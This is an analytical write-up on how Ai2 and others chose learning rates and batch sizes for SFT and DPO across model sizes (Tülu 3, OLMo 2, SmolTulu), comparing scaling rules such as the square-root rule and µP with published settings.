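The DPO evidence comes from three of the 8B trials on UltraFeedback, which all used the length-normalised loss, a $\beta$ of 5 and a batch size of 32. The summed learning rates in the table are based on an assumed 61,000 pairs.

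| Learning rate | Epochs | Updates | Summed learning rate | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 3 | 5,700 | $14 \times 10^{-4}$ | 53.4 |
| $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 1 | 1,900 | $4.8 \times 10^{-4}$ | 57.3 |
| $1 \times 10^{-7}$ | 3 | 5,700 | $2.9 \times 10^{-4}$ | 56.1 |

Repeating the data can't be the only reason the first run did worst, because the run at $1 \times 10^{-7}$ also went through the data three times. The first run probably moved the model too far, which Ai2 could fix with fewer or smaller updates.

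The remaining gap of 1.2 points between the two better runs is harder to explain. It is large compared with the spread between seeds in SFT of the 8B model, though nobody has published that spread for DPO. The slower run may have changed the model too little, or repeating the data may have done some harm. A one-epoch run at $3 \times 10^{-7}$ would have distinguished between these two explanations, because it would have had the same summed learning rate as the slower run without repeating the data.

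Ai2 published no epoch sweep for the 70B or the 405B, which both use the 8B's epoch counts. Two epochs of SFT could be too many at 405B, since a larger model may memorise its examples in fewer passes, but none of the published runs test this. *Olmo Hybrid* and *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* also use two epochs for SFT and one for DPO, but their published settings include no comparison with other epoch counts, so their use of the same values doesn't test it either.

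### The summed learning rate across sizes

The summed learning rate puts the differences in peak rate and batch size on one scale. With 939,344 examples and two epochs, SFT of the three Tülu 3 models works out as follows:

| SFT | Peak learning rate | Batch size | Updates | Summed learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 128 | 14,680 | 0.037 |
| Tülu 3 70B | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ | 128 | 14,680 | 0.015 |
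| Tülu 3 405B | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ | 256 | 7,340 | 0.007 |

Ai2 used the same learning rate for the 405B as for the 70B, but made half as many updates. The 405B's learning rate, summed over all updates, was therefore half the 70B's and a fifth of the 8B's. To match the 70B's number of updates without changing the 405B's batch size, Ai2 would have had to train the 405B for four epochs, using twice the compute.

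For DPO, the totals also depend on the size of each model's preference mix. The 405B's command loads a separate mix, assumed in the table to be as large as the 70B's (334,302 pairs). The 405B would reach the 70B's total only if its mix were twice that size. The last column gives the models' AlpacaEval 2 scores before and after DPO, from Ai2's model card.

| DPO | Peak learning rate | Updates | Summed learning rate | AlpacaEval 2 |
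|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 2,120 | $5.3 \times 10^{-4}$ | 12.4 → 33.5 |
| Tülu 3 70B | $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | 2,610 | $2.6 \times 10^{-4}$ | 26.3 → 49.6 |
| Tülu 3 405B | $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | about 1,300 | about $1.3 \times 10^{-4}$ | 30.4 → 49.8 |

The 70B's summed learning rate is half the 8B's, even though its peak rate is 2.5 times lower, because it had more pairs. The 405B's sum is about a quarter of the 8B's, yet DPO raised its AlpacaEval score by 19 points, compared with 21 for the 8B and 23 for the 70B. On this test at least, the 405B doesn't look undertrained. The same summed learning rate evidently doesn't produce the same change in behaviour at every size, so it is safer to use it to compare two runs of one model than to compare different models.

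Even for one model it is crude. It is roughly the distance a weight would travel under Adam if every update went in the same direction. If the direction were random each time, most of the movement would cancel, and the typical distance would be only

$$\text{peak learning rate} \times \sqrt{\frac{\text{updates}}{3}}$$

The summed learning rate is roughly how far a weight would move if every update pushed it in the same direction. If the directions were random, the distance would be about the peak learning rate times √(N/3), where N is the number of updates and the 3 comes from the linear decay. For SFT of the Tülu 3 8B, this is about 0.00035, a hundredth of the summed learning rate. Real training lies somewhere between the two. Halving the number of updates halves the first distance but reduces the second by only 29%. A larger batch also averages out more of the gradient noise, which makes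 the directions more consistent, so each update makes more progress. The summed learning rate doesn't account for this, so it probably exaggerates how much gentler the 405B's training was than the 70B's.

### The linear and square-root rules

When the batch size changes by a factor of $k$, developers commonly multiply the learning rate by either $k$ (the linear rule) or $\sqrt{k}$ (the square-root rule).

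The linear rule applies to stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each weight by the learning rate times the average gradient of the batch. Two updates with batches of 128, a learning rate of $\eta$ and average gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ move the weight by a total of $\eta(g_1 + g_2)$. Combining the two batches into one of 256 gives an average gradient of $(g_1 + g_2)/2$, so the single update needs a learning rate of $2\eta$ to move the weight as far. This assumes that the first small update would hardly have changed the second gradient. The linear rule keeps the learning rate summed over updates constant.

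Adam changes the calculation because it divides by the typical size of recent gradients. Write $\mu$ for the average gradient of one weight over all examples, and $\sigma$ for how much the gradient varies between examples. The average over a batch of $B$ examples still has noise of about $\sigma/\sqrt{B}$. When this noise is much larger than $\mu$, it determines the number that Adam divides by, and the average movement per update is

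$$\eta\,\frac{\mu}{\sigma/\sqrt{B}} = \eta\,\frac{\mu\sqrt{B}}{\sigma}$$

A batch $k$ times larger thus already increases the useful part of each update by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$. There are $k$ times fewer updates per epoch, so the useful movement over the epoch falls by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$, and multiplying the learning rate by $\sqrt{k}$ makes up for it. Each update also adds a random step of size about $\eta$, and these steps add up to a distance proportional to $\eta$ times the square root of the number of updates. The square-root rule keeps this distance the same too.

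*Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) credits this rule to Malladi and colleagues (2022), who derived it more rigorously. They also rescaled the coefficients of Adam's running averages, as *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) explains. These averages cover a certain number of recent updates, so doubling the batch size doubles the number of examples they cover, unless the developer shortens them. Ai2's commands don't set these coefficients for any model size.

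The argument fails for weights whose average gradient is larger than the noise. Adam moves these weights by about $\eta$ per update whatever the batch size, so only the linear rule would preserve their total movement. One rule may therefore not suit every weight in a model. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* reaches a related conclusion from a simplified model of training, in which different rules can work better for different directions of movement.

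Experiments in pretraining partly support the square-root rule. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites an earlier study of the language model BERT in which the rule worked better than the alternatives. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), the best learning rate grew as $B^{0.558}$, close to the rule's $B^{0.5}$, when the batch grew from 256,000 to 2 million tokens. That work constrains the size of the weights during training, so its exponent may not hold for ordinary Adam. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) found a much weaker relationship for Adam on a model with 30 million weights. The best learning rate rose only about threefold as the batch size grew from 1 to 1,024, while the square-root rule predicts a 32-fold increase.

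Applied to the 70B's rates, these relationships give the following values for a batch size of 256:

| Relationship | Factor for a doubled batch | SFT learning rate | DPO learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear rule | 2 | $4.0 \times 10^{-6}$ | $4.0 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Exponent of 0.558 | 1.47 | $2.9 \times 10^{-6}$ | $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Square-root rule | 1.41 | $2.8 \times 10^{-6}$ | $2.8 \times 10^{-7}$ |
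| Threefold rise from 1 to 1,024 | 1.12 | $2.2 \times 10^{-6}$ | $2.2 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Ai2's choice for the 405B | 1 | $2.0 \times 10^{-6}$ | $2.0 \times 10^{-7}$ |

Every relationship gives a higher rate for the 405B model than Ai2 used. The published SFT rates for the 70B and 405B models are both $2 \times 10^{-6}$, but by the square-root rule, the 405B's rate is equivalent to $1.4 \times 10^{-6}$ at a batch size of 128, about 30% lower than the 70B's. This fits Ai2's stated principle of using lower rates for larger models. If the weaker relationship holds, the reduction is only about 10%, which is too small to matter much.

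Three SFT runs at 8B with a batch size of 256 could show how the learning rate should scale with batch size on Ai2's data. The runs would use learning rates of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ (no adjustment), $7 \times 10^{-6}$ (square root) and $1 \times 10^{-5}$ (linear). Together they would take about 580 processor-hours, less than a fifth of what one SFT run of the 70B takes.

Batch size may matter little if the developer retunes the learning rate. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling*, the lowest loss at each batch size from 256,000 to 1 million tokens differed by no more than 0.001. Above some critical batch size, larger batches hurt performance. According to *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, recent pretraining studies find that this threshold grows with the amount of training data but hardly depends on model size. If that also holds in post-training, a batch size that works at 8B should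 be reasonable at 405B, and the learning rate is the setting that needs attention.

### SmolTulu

*SmolTulu* (Alrashed, 2024) was the first to test the Tülu 3 recipe's batch size on a much smaller model, within weeks of the recipe's release. It applied the recipe to SmolLM2-1.7B, a base model from Hugging Face, and studied the ratio of the learning rate to the batch size. For a fixed dataset and number of epochs, this ratio is proportional to the summed learning rate.

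Alrashed first fine-tuned a 135M model from the same family with many combinations of learning rate and batch size. Higher ratios of learning rate to batch size gave better results on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and ARC (school science questions), while lower ratios gave better results on HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation of a text) and IFEval (following precise instructions). Alrashed concluded that reasoning benefits from a high ratio and pattern recognition from a low one.

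The 1.7B model had two SFT versions with very different settings:

| | High-ratio version | Low-ratio version | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | $9 \times 10^{-5}$ | $3.1 \times 10^{-6}$ | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Batch size | 8 | 32 | 128 |
| Ratio | $11.25 \times 10^{-6}$ | $0.097 \times 10^{-6}$ | $0.039 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| GSM8K | 49.0 | 42.8 | – |
| IFEval | 61.0 | 47.8 | – |
| ARC | 51.0 | 55.6 | – |
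| HellaSwag | 61.5 | 67.5 | – |

At 1.7B, GSM8K and HellaSwag favoured the same direction as at 135M, but ARC and IFEval reversed, so the division into reasoning and pattern recognition no longer holds. Alrashed also labels ARC inconsistently, as a reasoning task when discussing the 135M model and as a pattern-recognition task when discussing DPO. Alrashed suggests that a very small model has to trade one kind of learning against another, while a larger one has the capacity for both, but this is only a guess, based on one small grid and two larger runs.

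The two versions also differ by a factor of 29 in learning rate but only 4 in batch size, so most of the difference in the ratio comes from the learning rate. A run at $9 \times 10^{-5}$ with a batch size of 32 might have scored about the same as the high-ratio version. The result is good evidence that gentle and aggressive training lead to different strengths, but weak evidence about the effect of batch size.

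Ai2 chooses settings by average score, but two learning rates with equal averages can produce quite different models. Alrashed ran seven tests on each version. Scores on a single test differ by up to 13 points, while the averages are 49.6 for the high ratio and 48.9 for the low one. Adding or dropping one test could therefore change which rate scores highest in a sweep.

For DPO, Alrashed again compared a high-ratio run (a learning rate of $8 \times 10^{-7}$ and a batch size of 12) with a low-ratio run ($5 \times 10^{-7}$ and 32), both using Ai2's $\beta$ of 5 and one epoch. The high-ratio model scored 51.6 on GSM8K and 67.7 on IFEval, while the low-ratio model scored 44.7 and 56.6. Similar gaps were already present after SFT, so the models probably inherited most of the difference. Alrashed notes that separating the effects of the two stages would require DPO runs from several SFT checkpoints,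 and that the findings may be specific to SmolLM2.

### Later work on batch size in fine-tuning

Another developer later adapted the recipe for a model of almost the same size, with settings much closer to Ai2's. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) describes a 1.5B model trained with an SFT learning rate of $1 \times 10^{-5}$ and a batch size of 128, then a DPO learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ and a batch size of 64. In both stages, the ratio of learning rate to batch size is twice that of Tülu 3 8B, but the SFT ratio is 144 times lower than in Alrashed's high-ratio version. The developer tried several datasets and settings for DPO but reports no sweep over batch sizes, so the choice shows only that a small model can be usable without an extreme ratio.

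*Skip-Thinking* (2025) compares batch sizes more directly, though on GPT2-base, a very small and old model. The researchers trained it to reproduce a larger model's step-by-step reasoning, and its scores on several reasoning tasks rose as the batch got smaller. They argue that small batches lead to solutions that generalise better. But smaller batches also mean more updates per epoch, so unless the learning rate was lowered to match, the scores may have risen simply because the model needed more training. The same ambiguity affects Alrashed's GSM8K result.

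*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that almost all research on how learning rate and batch size interact concerns pretraining. Nobody had tested whether the best combination for fine-tuning holds across model sizes, families and datasets, so the paper varies both settings together across nine models from two families, using four datasets. Ai2 had no such study to draw on when it chose a batch size for the 405B model.

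Ai2 later measured batch size in tokens instead of examples, setting it at 1 million tokens for SFT in *Olmo Hybrid*. It used this batch size and a learning rate of $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$ for two datasets, one with long written-out reasoning and one with ordinary answers. The reasoning examples are about ten times as long on average, so a batch holds about a tenth as many, and the reasoning run makes about 14 times as many updates. Ai2 used the same learning rate for both runs, which fits a rule based on tokens per batch, whereas a rule based on examples per batch would call for different rates.

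## Reasons for lowering the learning rate as models grow

Ai2 justifies the 405B's learning rates by saying that it followed earlier Tülu and Llama work in lowering the rate for larger models, "training with a 'lighter touch'". The 405B's rates are lower than the 8B's but the same as the 70B's.

The argument for lowering the learning rate has four premises. Developers have successfully tuned larger models with lower rates before. A larger model needs less change to learn the same behaviour. It is also damaged more by an update that is too large. Finally, a sweep at 405B is too expensive, so the developer has to pick a rate in advance. Ai2 states only the precedent and the cost of a sweep, and implies the other two premises with the phrase "lighter touch".

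### Earlier Tülu and Llama models

Ai2 cites *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), Meta's paper on an earlier generation of Llama, for the practice of using lower learning rates in SFT of larger models. Ai2 had already done this in Tülu 2, which it built on Llama 2. The Tülu 2 paper, *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023), gives an SFT learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ for the 7B and 13B models and $1 \times 10^{-5}$ for the 70B. It reports no sweep behind these values and describes trying out settings only for QLoRA, a memory-saving method that freezes the original weights in compressed form and trains small added matrices.

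For DPO, however, Ivison and colleagues used the same learning rate, $5 \times 10^{-7}$, at all three sizes. They took this rate and the other settings from Zephyr-Beta, an earlier 7B model, and were surprised that these settings worked at every size. Nathan Lambert, one of the developers, recalls in the Interconnects newsletter post *RLHF progress* that the 70B's first run succeeded with settings copied directly from Zephyr. So when Ai2 lowered the DPO rate for the Tülu 3 70B, it was extending its SFT practice to DPO, where it had previously kept the rate constant across sizes.

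Other developers who fine-tuned Llama 2 also lowered the learning rate for the 70B model, but by very different factors. *AgentTuning* (2023) trained the chat versions to act as agents, and *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024) trained the base models on synthetic instructions.

| Llama 2 fine-tuning | 7B | 13B | 70B | 7B rate divided by 70B rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
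| SFT, Ivison and colleagues | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | 2 |
| SFT, *AgentTuning* | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | 5 |
| SFT, *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | – | $5.5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 1.8 |
| DPO, Ivison and colleagues | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 1 |

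The SFT learning rates at 7B differ by a factor of five between these recipes, while two of the three recipes change the rate by only about a factor of two between 7B and 70B. Data, batch size and habit evidently affect the choice of rate at least as much as model size does. The precedents show that lower rates can work for large models, but they are weak evidence that higher rates would have been worse, because developers often copy settings from each other and four similar choices may come from a single guess.

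### Whether large models need less change

Some of Ai2's results suggest that a more capable model has less to learn. In its RLVR experiments on GSM8K, Ai2 started some runs from a DPO model and others from the weaker SFT model used to train it. Both reached the same training rewards, but the SFT model moved further from its starting point. The two models differ in training, not size, so the result applies to larger models only if they resemble better-trained ones in this respect.

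QLoRA restricts how fine-tuning can change the weights, and Ivison and colleagues found that this restriction hurt large models less. The average score with QLoRA was 5.3 points below that of full fine-tuning at 7B, 3.6 points below at 13B and 2.4 points below at 70B. Better data also mattered less at 70B, where the Tülu 2 dataset improved on its predecessor by only 1%, compared with 13% at 7B. Both results fit the idea that a large base model is already close to the behaviour that SFT teaches.

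A model that needs less change doesn't necessarily need a lower learning rate, though, because it could make fewer updates at the usual rate. QLoRA restricts the form of the change, not its size, and Ivison and colleagues ran it at a high rate ($1 \times 10^{-4}$) for five epochs. The best reason to prefer a lower rate is that Adam's steps don't necessarily shrink as the loss falls. If a large model learns the task early in the run, its weights will keep moving, partly in random directions, until the schedule lowers the rate.

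### Whether large updates do more damage

Tülu 2 is a useful test of the damage premise because Ivison and colleagues trained three sizes of one model family with the same DPO data and settings. The table shows how scores changed from the SFT model to the DPO model. TydiQA tests question answering in several languages, MT-Bench grades conversations from 1 to 10, and the last column averages the other six tests in the suite.

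| Model | TydiQA | MT-Bench | Average of six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 7B | −1.9 | −0.03 | +3.1 |
| Tülu 2 13B | −13.5 | +0.30 | +2.4 |
| Tülu 2 70B | −17.8 | +0.40 | +1.0 |

The drop in TydiQA score grew sharply with model size, as the premise implies. Ivison and colleagues attribute the drop to the training data, which was mostly English, but all three models had the same data, so this doesn't explain why the larger ones lost more. On MT-Bench, the larger models gained more. Gains on the other tests shrank with size, but this is weak evidence because the 70B was already near the top of some of them. Nobody trained the 70B on the same data at a lower learning rate, so we don't know whether that would have preserved its TydiQA score or how much it would have reduced its MT-Bench gain.

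The clearest case of damage from a high learning rate comes from RLVR, the third stage of Tülu 3. Ai2 trained the 70B with a learning rate of $1 \times 10^{-7}$, a third of the 8B's, and tracked the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of its starting point. The divergence stayed well below 1 for the whole run. This surprised Ai2, which thought the lower rate was probably the reason. In early trials with a higher rate, the divergence could explode at the start, and the average score dropped noticeably.

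The lower rate kept the 70B intact, but the 70B also learned little. RLVR raised the 8B's score by 3.3 points on GSM8K and 1.7 on MATH, a set of competition problems. The 70B gained nothing on GSM8K and 0.7 points on MATH. The learning rate is probably not the only cause. The 70B started at 93.5 on GSM8K, which left little room to improve, and its batch size was 640, compared with 224 for the 8B. The penalty for moving away from the starting model may also have been much stronger. Ai2 reports the 70B's penalty coefficient as 0.7 in the text and 0.07 in the table, compared with 0.05 for the 8B. If 0.7 is right, the penalty alone could have kept the 70B close to its starting model.

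The 405B gives further reason to doubt that the low learning rate limited the 70B. Ai2 trained it with the same RLVR learning rate of $1 \times 10^{-7}$, using only MATH problems and a much larger batch. Its MATH score rose by more than 5 points within 25 steps and by 7.4 points in total, so a large model can evidently still learn quickly at this rate when it has room to improve.

### The cost of guessing wrong

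Ai2 was right about how much compute a learning-rate sweep of the 405B would take. One SFT run of the 70B took 3,200 processor-hours. If processor time grows in proportion to model size, one run of the 405B takes about 18,500, and a sweep of three rates would take about 56,000. If results varied between seeds as much as they did for the 70B, a sweep with one run per rate could easily rank the rates in the wrong order.

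This justifies using a rule instead of a sweep, but it doesn't favour a rule that lowers the rate, since reusing the 8B's rate would have saved just as much compute. The lower rate is the better guess only if a rate that is too high does more harm than one that is too low. The limited evidence supports this. In the 70B's DPO sweep, each rate did better on one of two data mixes, but the higher rate trailed by about twice as much on its worse mix as the lower rate did on the other. The exploding RLVR runs fit the same pattern. A developer can also keep training an undertrained model, but usually has to restart a damaged one from an earlier checkpoint.

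I think this is a better reason to lower the learning rate than the precedents. But it is about risk, so it would justify a cautious rate for any model too expensive to tune, even if the best rate didn't depend on size.

### The theory of transfer across width

There is also a theoretical reason to expect lower rates in larger models. It concerns width. In a layer of width $n$, each output is a sum of $n$ inputs, each multiplied by its own weight. Adam moves every weight by about the learning rate $\eta$, in whichever direction lowers the loss. For a given example, these small movements mostly push the output the same way, so they add up instead of cancelling:

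$$\text{change in output} \approx \eta \times n \times \text{typical size of an input}$$

With inputs of about 1 and a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, one update changes a layer's output by up to 0.02 at a width of 4,096 and 0.04 at a width of 8,192. Halving the learning rate for the wider layer brings the change back to 0.02. The best learning rate for such a layer should therefore be inversely proportional to its width.

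*Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) turned this kind of reasoning into a pretraining method based on the maximal update parametrisation (µP), a set of rules for the initial weights and learning rate of each type of layer. In the hidden layers, the variance of the initial weights and Adam's learning rate are both proportional to one over the width. According to Yang and colleagues, a developer can then tune a small model and transfer the settings to the full-sized one without tuning the large model. Under the standard parametrisation, where all layers share one learning rate, the developer has to retune at every size (*Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures*, 2026).

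µP does not lower every rate. The embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers, keeps its learning rate as the model gets wider, because each of its outputs depends on a single weight and not on a sum of $n$ terms. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) tested all 16 combinations of the differences between µP and the standard parametrisation in pretraining. The embedding rate accounted for most of the benefit, and too low a rate there could make training unstable. Ai2 gives one learning rate per run, so when it lowers the rate for a wider model, it presumably lowers the embedding layer's rate as well. Even in pretraining, that would be only part of what the theory recommends.

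### Why the theory does not cover fine-tuning

*Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* gives two reasons why a pretrained model doesn't meet the theory's conditions. The theory derives its rules from random initial weights, whereas fine-tuning starts from weights that pretraining has shaped in ways that are hard to describe. A pretrained model's width is also fixed, so there is no narrow version of it to tune. The Llama 3.1 8B, for example, was trained separately from the 70B and has fewer layers, so it is not a narrow copy of the larger model.

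The OLMo 2 base models did not follow µP in pretraining either. Walsh and colleagues initialized every model's weights with the same standard deviation, 0.02, whereas µP would have made it about 11% smaller at a width of 5,120 than at 4,096. The peak pretraining rates were $3 \times 10^{-4}$ for the 7B, $9 \times 10^{-4}$ for the 13B and $6 \times 10^{-4}$ for the 32B, so they didn't fall steadily with size.

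Training length is another difficulty. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research finding that µP transfer works mainly early in training, unless developers adjust the weight decay. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) found that the best settings also change with the number of training tokens. Post-training begins after trillions of tokens, well past the early phase.

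*Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026) extends the theory to fine-tuning, both in the ordinary form and with LoRA, the method that QLoRA builds on. It finds that the learning rate for fine-tuning all the weights of a layer should again fall as one over the width. The proof assumes a single trainable layer, one training example and a simplified Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient. For LoRA, the exponent depends on how the added matrices are initialised. In one common set-up the rate falls as one over the width, and in another as one over its square root. The paper's main experiments vary the size of the added matrices, so they don't test the width rule across a model family.

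*Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*, by the same researchers, looks for a rule that needs no second model. They train only the last $k$ blocks (layers) of a model and find that the best rate falls roughly as $1/k$ with weights stored in 32-bit precision, and as $1/\sqrt{k}$ with weights stored in 16-bit. The reasoning resembles the argument for width, since each additional trained block adds to the total change. The researchers don't claim that the rule holds between models of different depth. If it did, going from the 13B's 40 layers to the 32B's 64 would lower the SFT rate from $5 \times 10^{-6}$ to between $3.1 \times 10^{-6}$ and $4.0 \times 10^{-6}$, and Ai2 chose $4 \times 10^{-6}$. The rule would also lower the DPO rate, but Ai2's best DPO rate rose.

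### The width rule and Ai2's rates

The table takes the smallest model of each family as the starting point and lowers its rates in proportion to width.

| Model | Width | SFT rate predicted | SFT rate used | DPO rate predicted | DPO rate used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 4,096 | – | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | – | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Tülu 3 70B | 8,192 | $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$ | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$ | $2 \times 10^{-7}$ |
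| Tülu 3 405B | 16,384 | $1.25 \times 10^{-6}$ | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1.25 \times 10^{-7}$ | $2 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4,096 | – | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | – | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| OLMo 2 13B | 5,120 | $1.6 \times 10^{-5}$ | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | $8 \times 10^{-7}$ | $8 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| OLMo 2 32B | 5,120 | $1.6 \times 10^{-5}$ | $4 \times 10^{-6}$ | $8 \times 10^{-7}$ | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ |

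The rule fits Tülu 3 quite well. The 70B's rates are 20% below the prediction. The 405B's are 60% above it, but adjusting for the doubled batch size with the square-root rule raises the predicted SFT rate to $1.8 \times 10^{-6}$, close to the rate used. But the good fit at 405B is not evidence for the theory, because Ai2 never searched for a rate at that size.

For SFT of OLMo 2, the rule predicts learning rates three to four times those Ai2 used. This gap doesn't clearly refute the rule, because Ai2 never tried the predicted rate on either larger model. It is twice the highest rate in the 13B's sweep and more than three times the highest in the 32B's. The rule fits the preview models much better. From the 7B's $1 \times 10^{-5}$, it predicts $8 \times 10^{-6}$ for the 13B, only 7% above the rate used. Whether the results support the theory therefore depends on which of Ai2's two rates for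 the 7B we start from.

The DPO sweeps are a fairer test because they include the predicted rates. At 13B the predicted rate did best, although that result could be due to noise. At 32B, Ai2 tried the predicted $8 \times 10^{-7}$, but a rate 2.5 times as high did better. The 13B and 32B models have the same width, so any rule based on width alone would give them the same rate.

Thinking Machines, a company that offers fine-tuning as a service, estimated the effect of width from experiments instead of theory. In Thinking Machines' *Supervised Learning Hyperparameters*, the recommended rate for full fine-tuning is

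$$5 \times 10^{-5} \times \left(\frac{2000}{\text{width}}\right)^{p}$$

with $p = 0.781$ for Llama models and $p = 0.0775$ for Qwen models, which the Chinese company Alibaba develops. A $p$ of 1 would match the width theory. Doubling the width lowers the recommended rate by 42% for Llama but by only 5% for Qwen. From the Tülu 3 8B's SFT rate, the Llama exponent predicts $2.9 \times 10^{-6}$ for the 70B and $1.7 \times 10^{-6}$ for the 405B, a slightly better match at 405B than the theory's.

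Thinking Machines reports that its learning rates gave a loss within 0.5% of the best found in exhaustive sweeps across various datasets, batch sizes and LoRA settings. If both exponents are right, the effect of width on the best learning rate varies between model families, and a rule fitted to one family can be badly wrong for another. The company doesn't offer a rate for OLMo, and the function that applies its formula, *tinker_cookbook.hyperparam_utils.get_lr*, returns an error for any model outside the Llama and Qwen families.

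### Powers of the parameter count

Developers usually describe a model by its number of parameters, so it would be convenient to have a rule of the form "rate proportional to $N^p$", where $N$ is that number. Two models with rates $r_1$ and $r_2$ give

$$p = \frac{\log(r_2/r_1)}{\log(N_2/N_1)}$$

An exponent of −1 would halve the rate for each doubling of the model, and an exponent of 0 would leave it unchanged. Ai2's SFT rates give the following values:

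| Step | Growth in parameters | Change in SFT rate | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 7B to 13B | 1.9× | none | 0 |
| Tülu 2 13B to 70B | 5.4× | ÷ 2 | −0.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B to 70B | 8.8× | ÷ 2.5 | −0.4 |
| Tülu 3 70B to 405B | 5.8× | none | 0 |
| OLMo 2 7B to 13B | 1.9× | ÷ 4 | −2.2 |
| OLMo 2 13B to 32B | 2.5× | ÷ 1.25 | −0.25 |

The exponent of −0.4 between the Tülu 3 8B and 70B is close to the −0.3 that the width theory implies, since width doubles while the number of parameters grows almost ninefold. The exponents of zero come from learning rates that Ai2 set without a published sweep, so they reflect Ai2's habits rather than the rates that work best for the models. The −2.2 is large partly because the number of parameters less than doubles, so a moderate error in either learning rate changes the exponent a lot. If Ai2 had kept the preview rates, the exponent for the same step would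 be −0.5.

The OLMo 2 sweeps allow a wider range of exponents relating learning rate to model size than the chosen rates suggest. Any single exponent between about −0.5 and −1 fits the ranges estimated earlier for the three models' best SFT rates. Moving from 7B to 70B would mean dividing the rate by about 3 at one end of this range and by 10 at the other, so the range is too wide to replace a sweep.

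For DPO, the same calculation from the 13B to the 32B model gives a positive exponent, between 0.4 and 1.4. Other differences between the two DPO runs may explain why the learning rate rose. The same two base models gave a negative exponent in SFT, where the data also changed, so the number of parameters can't explain both signs.

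## Differences between base models of similar size

Models with about the same number of parameters can need different learning rates. Ai2 found this when it moved its recipe from Llama 3.1 to OLMo 2. Walsh and colleagues call it a key finding that OLMo 2 "required significantly higher learning rates", but they don't give a reason.

For SFT, Ai2 used a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ for OLMo 2 7B and $5 \times 10^{-6}$ for Tülu 3 8B, which it built on Llama 3.1. For DPO, it used $1 \times 10^{-6}$ for OLMo 2 and $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for Tülu 3. The two base models have the same width, so a rule based on width would give them the same rates. The SFT sets differ by only 240 examples, and the batch size, number of epochs and loss were probably the same. The preference data differed more, because Ai2 replaced many of the models that wrote the answers and used 35% more pairs for OLMo 2.

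### How well the finding holds

There is fairly good evidence that OLMo 2 works better with higher DPO learning rates than Tülu 3 used. Ai2 tried the Tülu 3 8B's rate on both OLMo 2 7B and 13B, and higher rates did better. Each of the three DPO rates it chose for OLMo 2 is also higher than any of the three it chose for Tülu 3.

For SFT, the evidence doesn't show that the OLMo 2 7B "required" a higher learning rate than the Tülu 3 8B. The lowest rate in the 7B's sweep was twice the Tülu 3 8B's, so the sweep didn't test whether that lower rate would have worked. In the published runs, $4 \times 10^{-6}$ with three epochs scored as well as $1 \times 10^{-5}$ with two. The larger OLMo 2 models don't show the pattern either. The 13B used the same rate as the Tülu 3 8B, and the 32B's rate lies between those of the Tülu 3 8B and 70B. The fourfold gap in SFT therefore appears only in the 7B, which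 may have tolerated a high rate without needing it.

A comparison from outside Ai2 also found differences between base models. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) tuned several preference losses on fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 7B (apparently the first generation, judging by its name). These are the learning rates it selected:

| Loss | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 7B |
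|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $1 \times 10^{-7}$ | $3 \times 10^{-7}$ | $3 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| N-DPO (the paper's variant) | $3 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| SimPO | $1 \times 10^{-7}$ | $3 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| N-SimPO (the paper's variant) | $1 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ | $3 \times 10^{-7}$ |

The learning rate selected for Mistral was about a third of Llama's with three of the losses and a tenth with N-SimPO. OLMo's rate matched Llama's with DPO and N-DPO, matched Mistral's with SimPO, and fell between the two with N-SimPO, so the difference in rate between two base models can depend on the loss. The selected rates take only three values, each about three times the next lower one. These are too far apart to show a twofold difference like the one Ai2 found for DPO.

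### Five recipes at 7B and 8B

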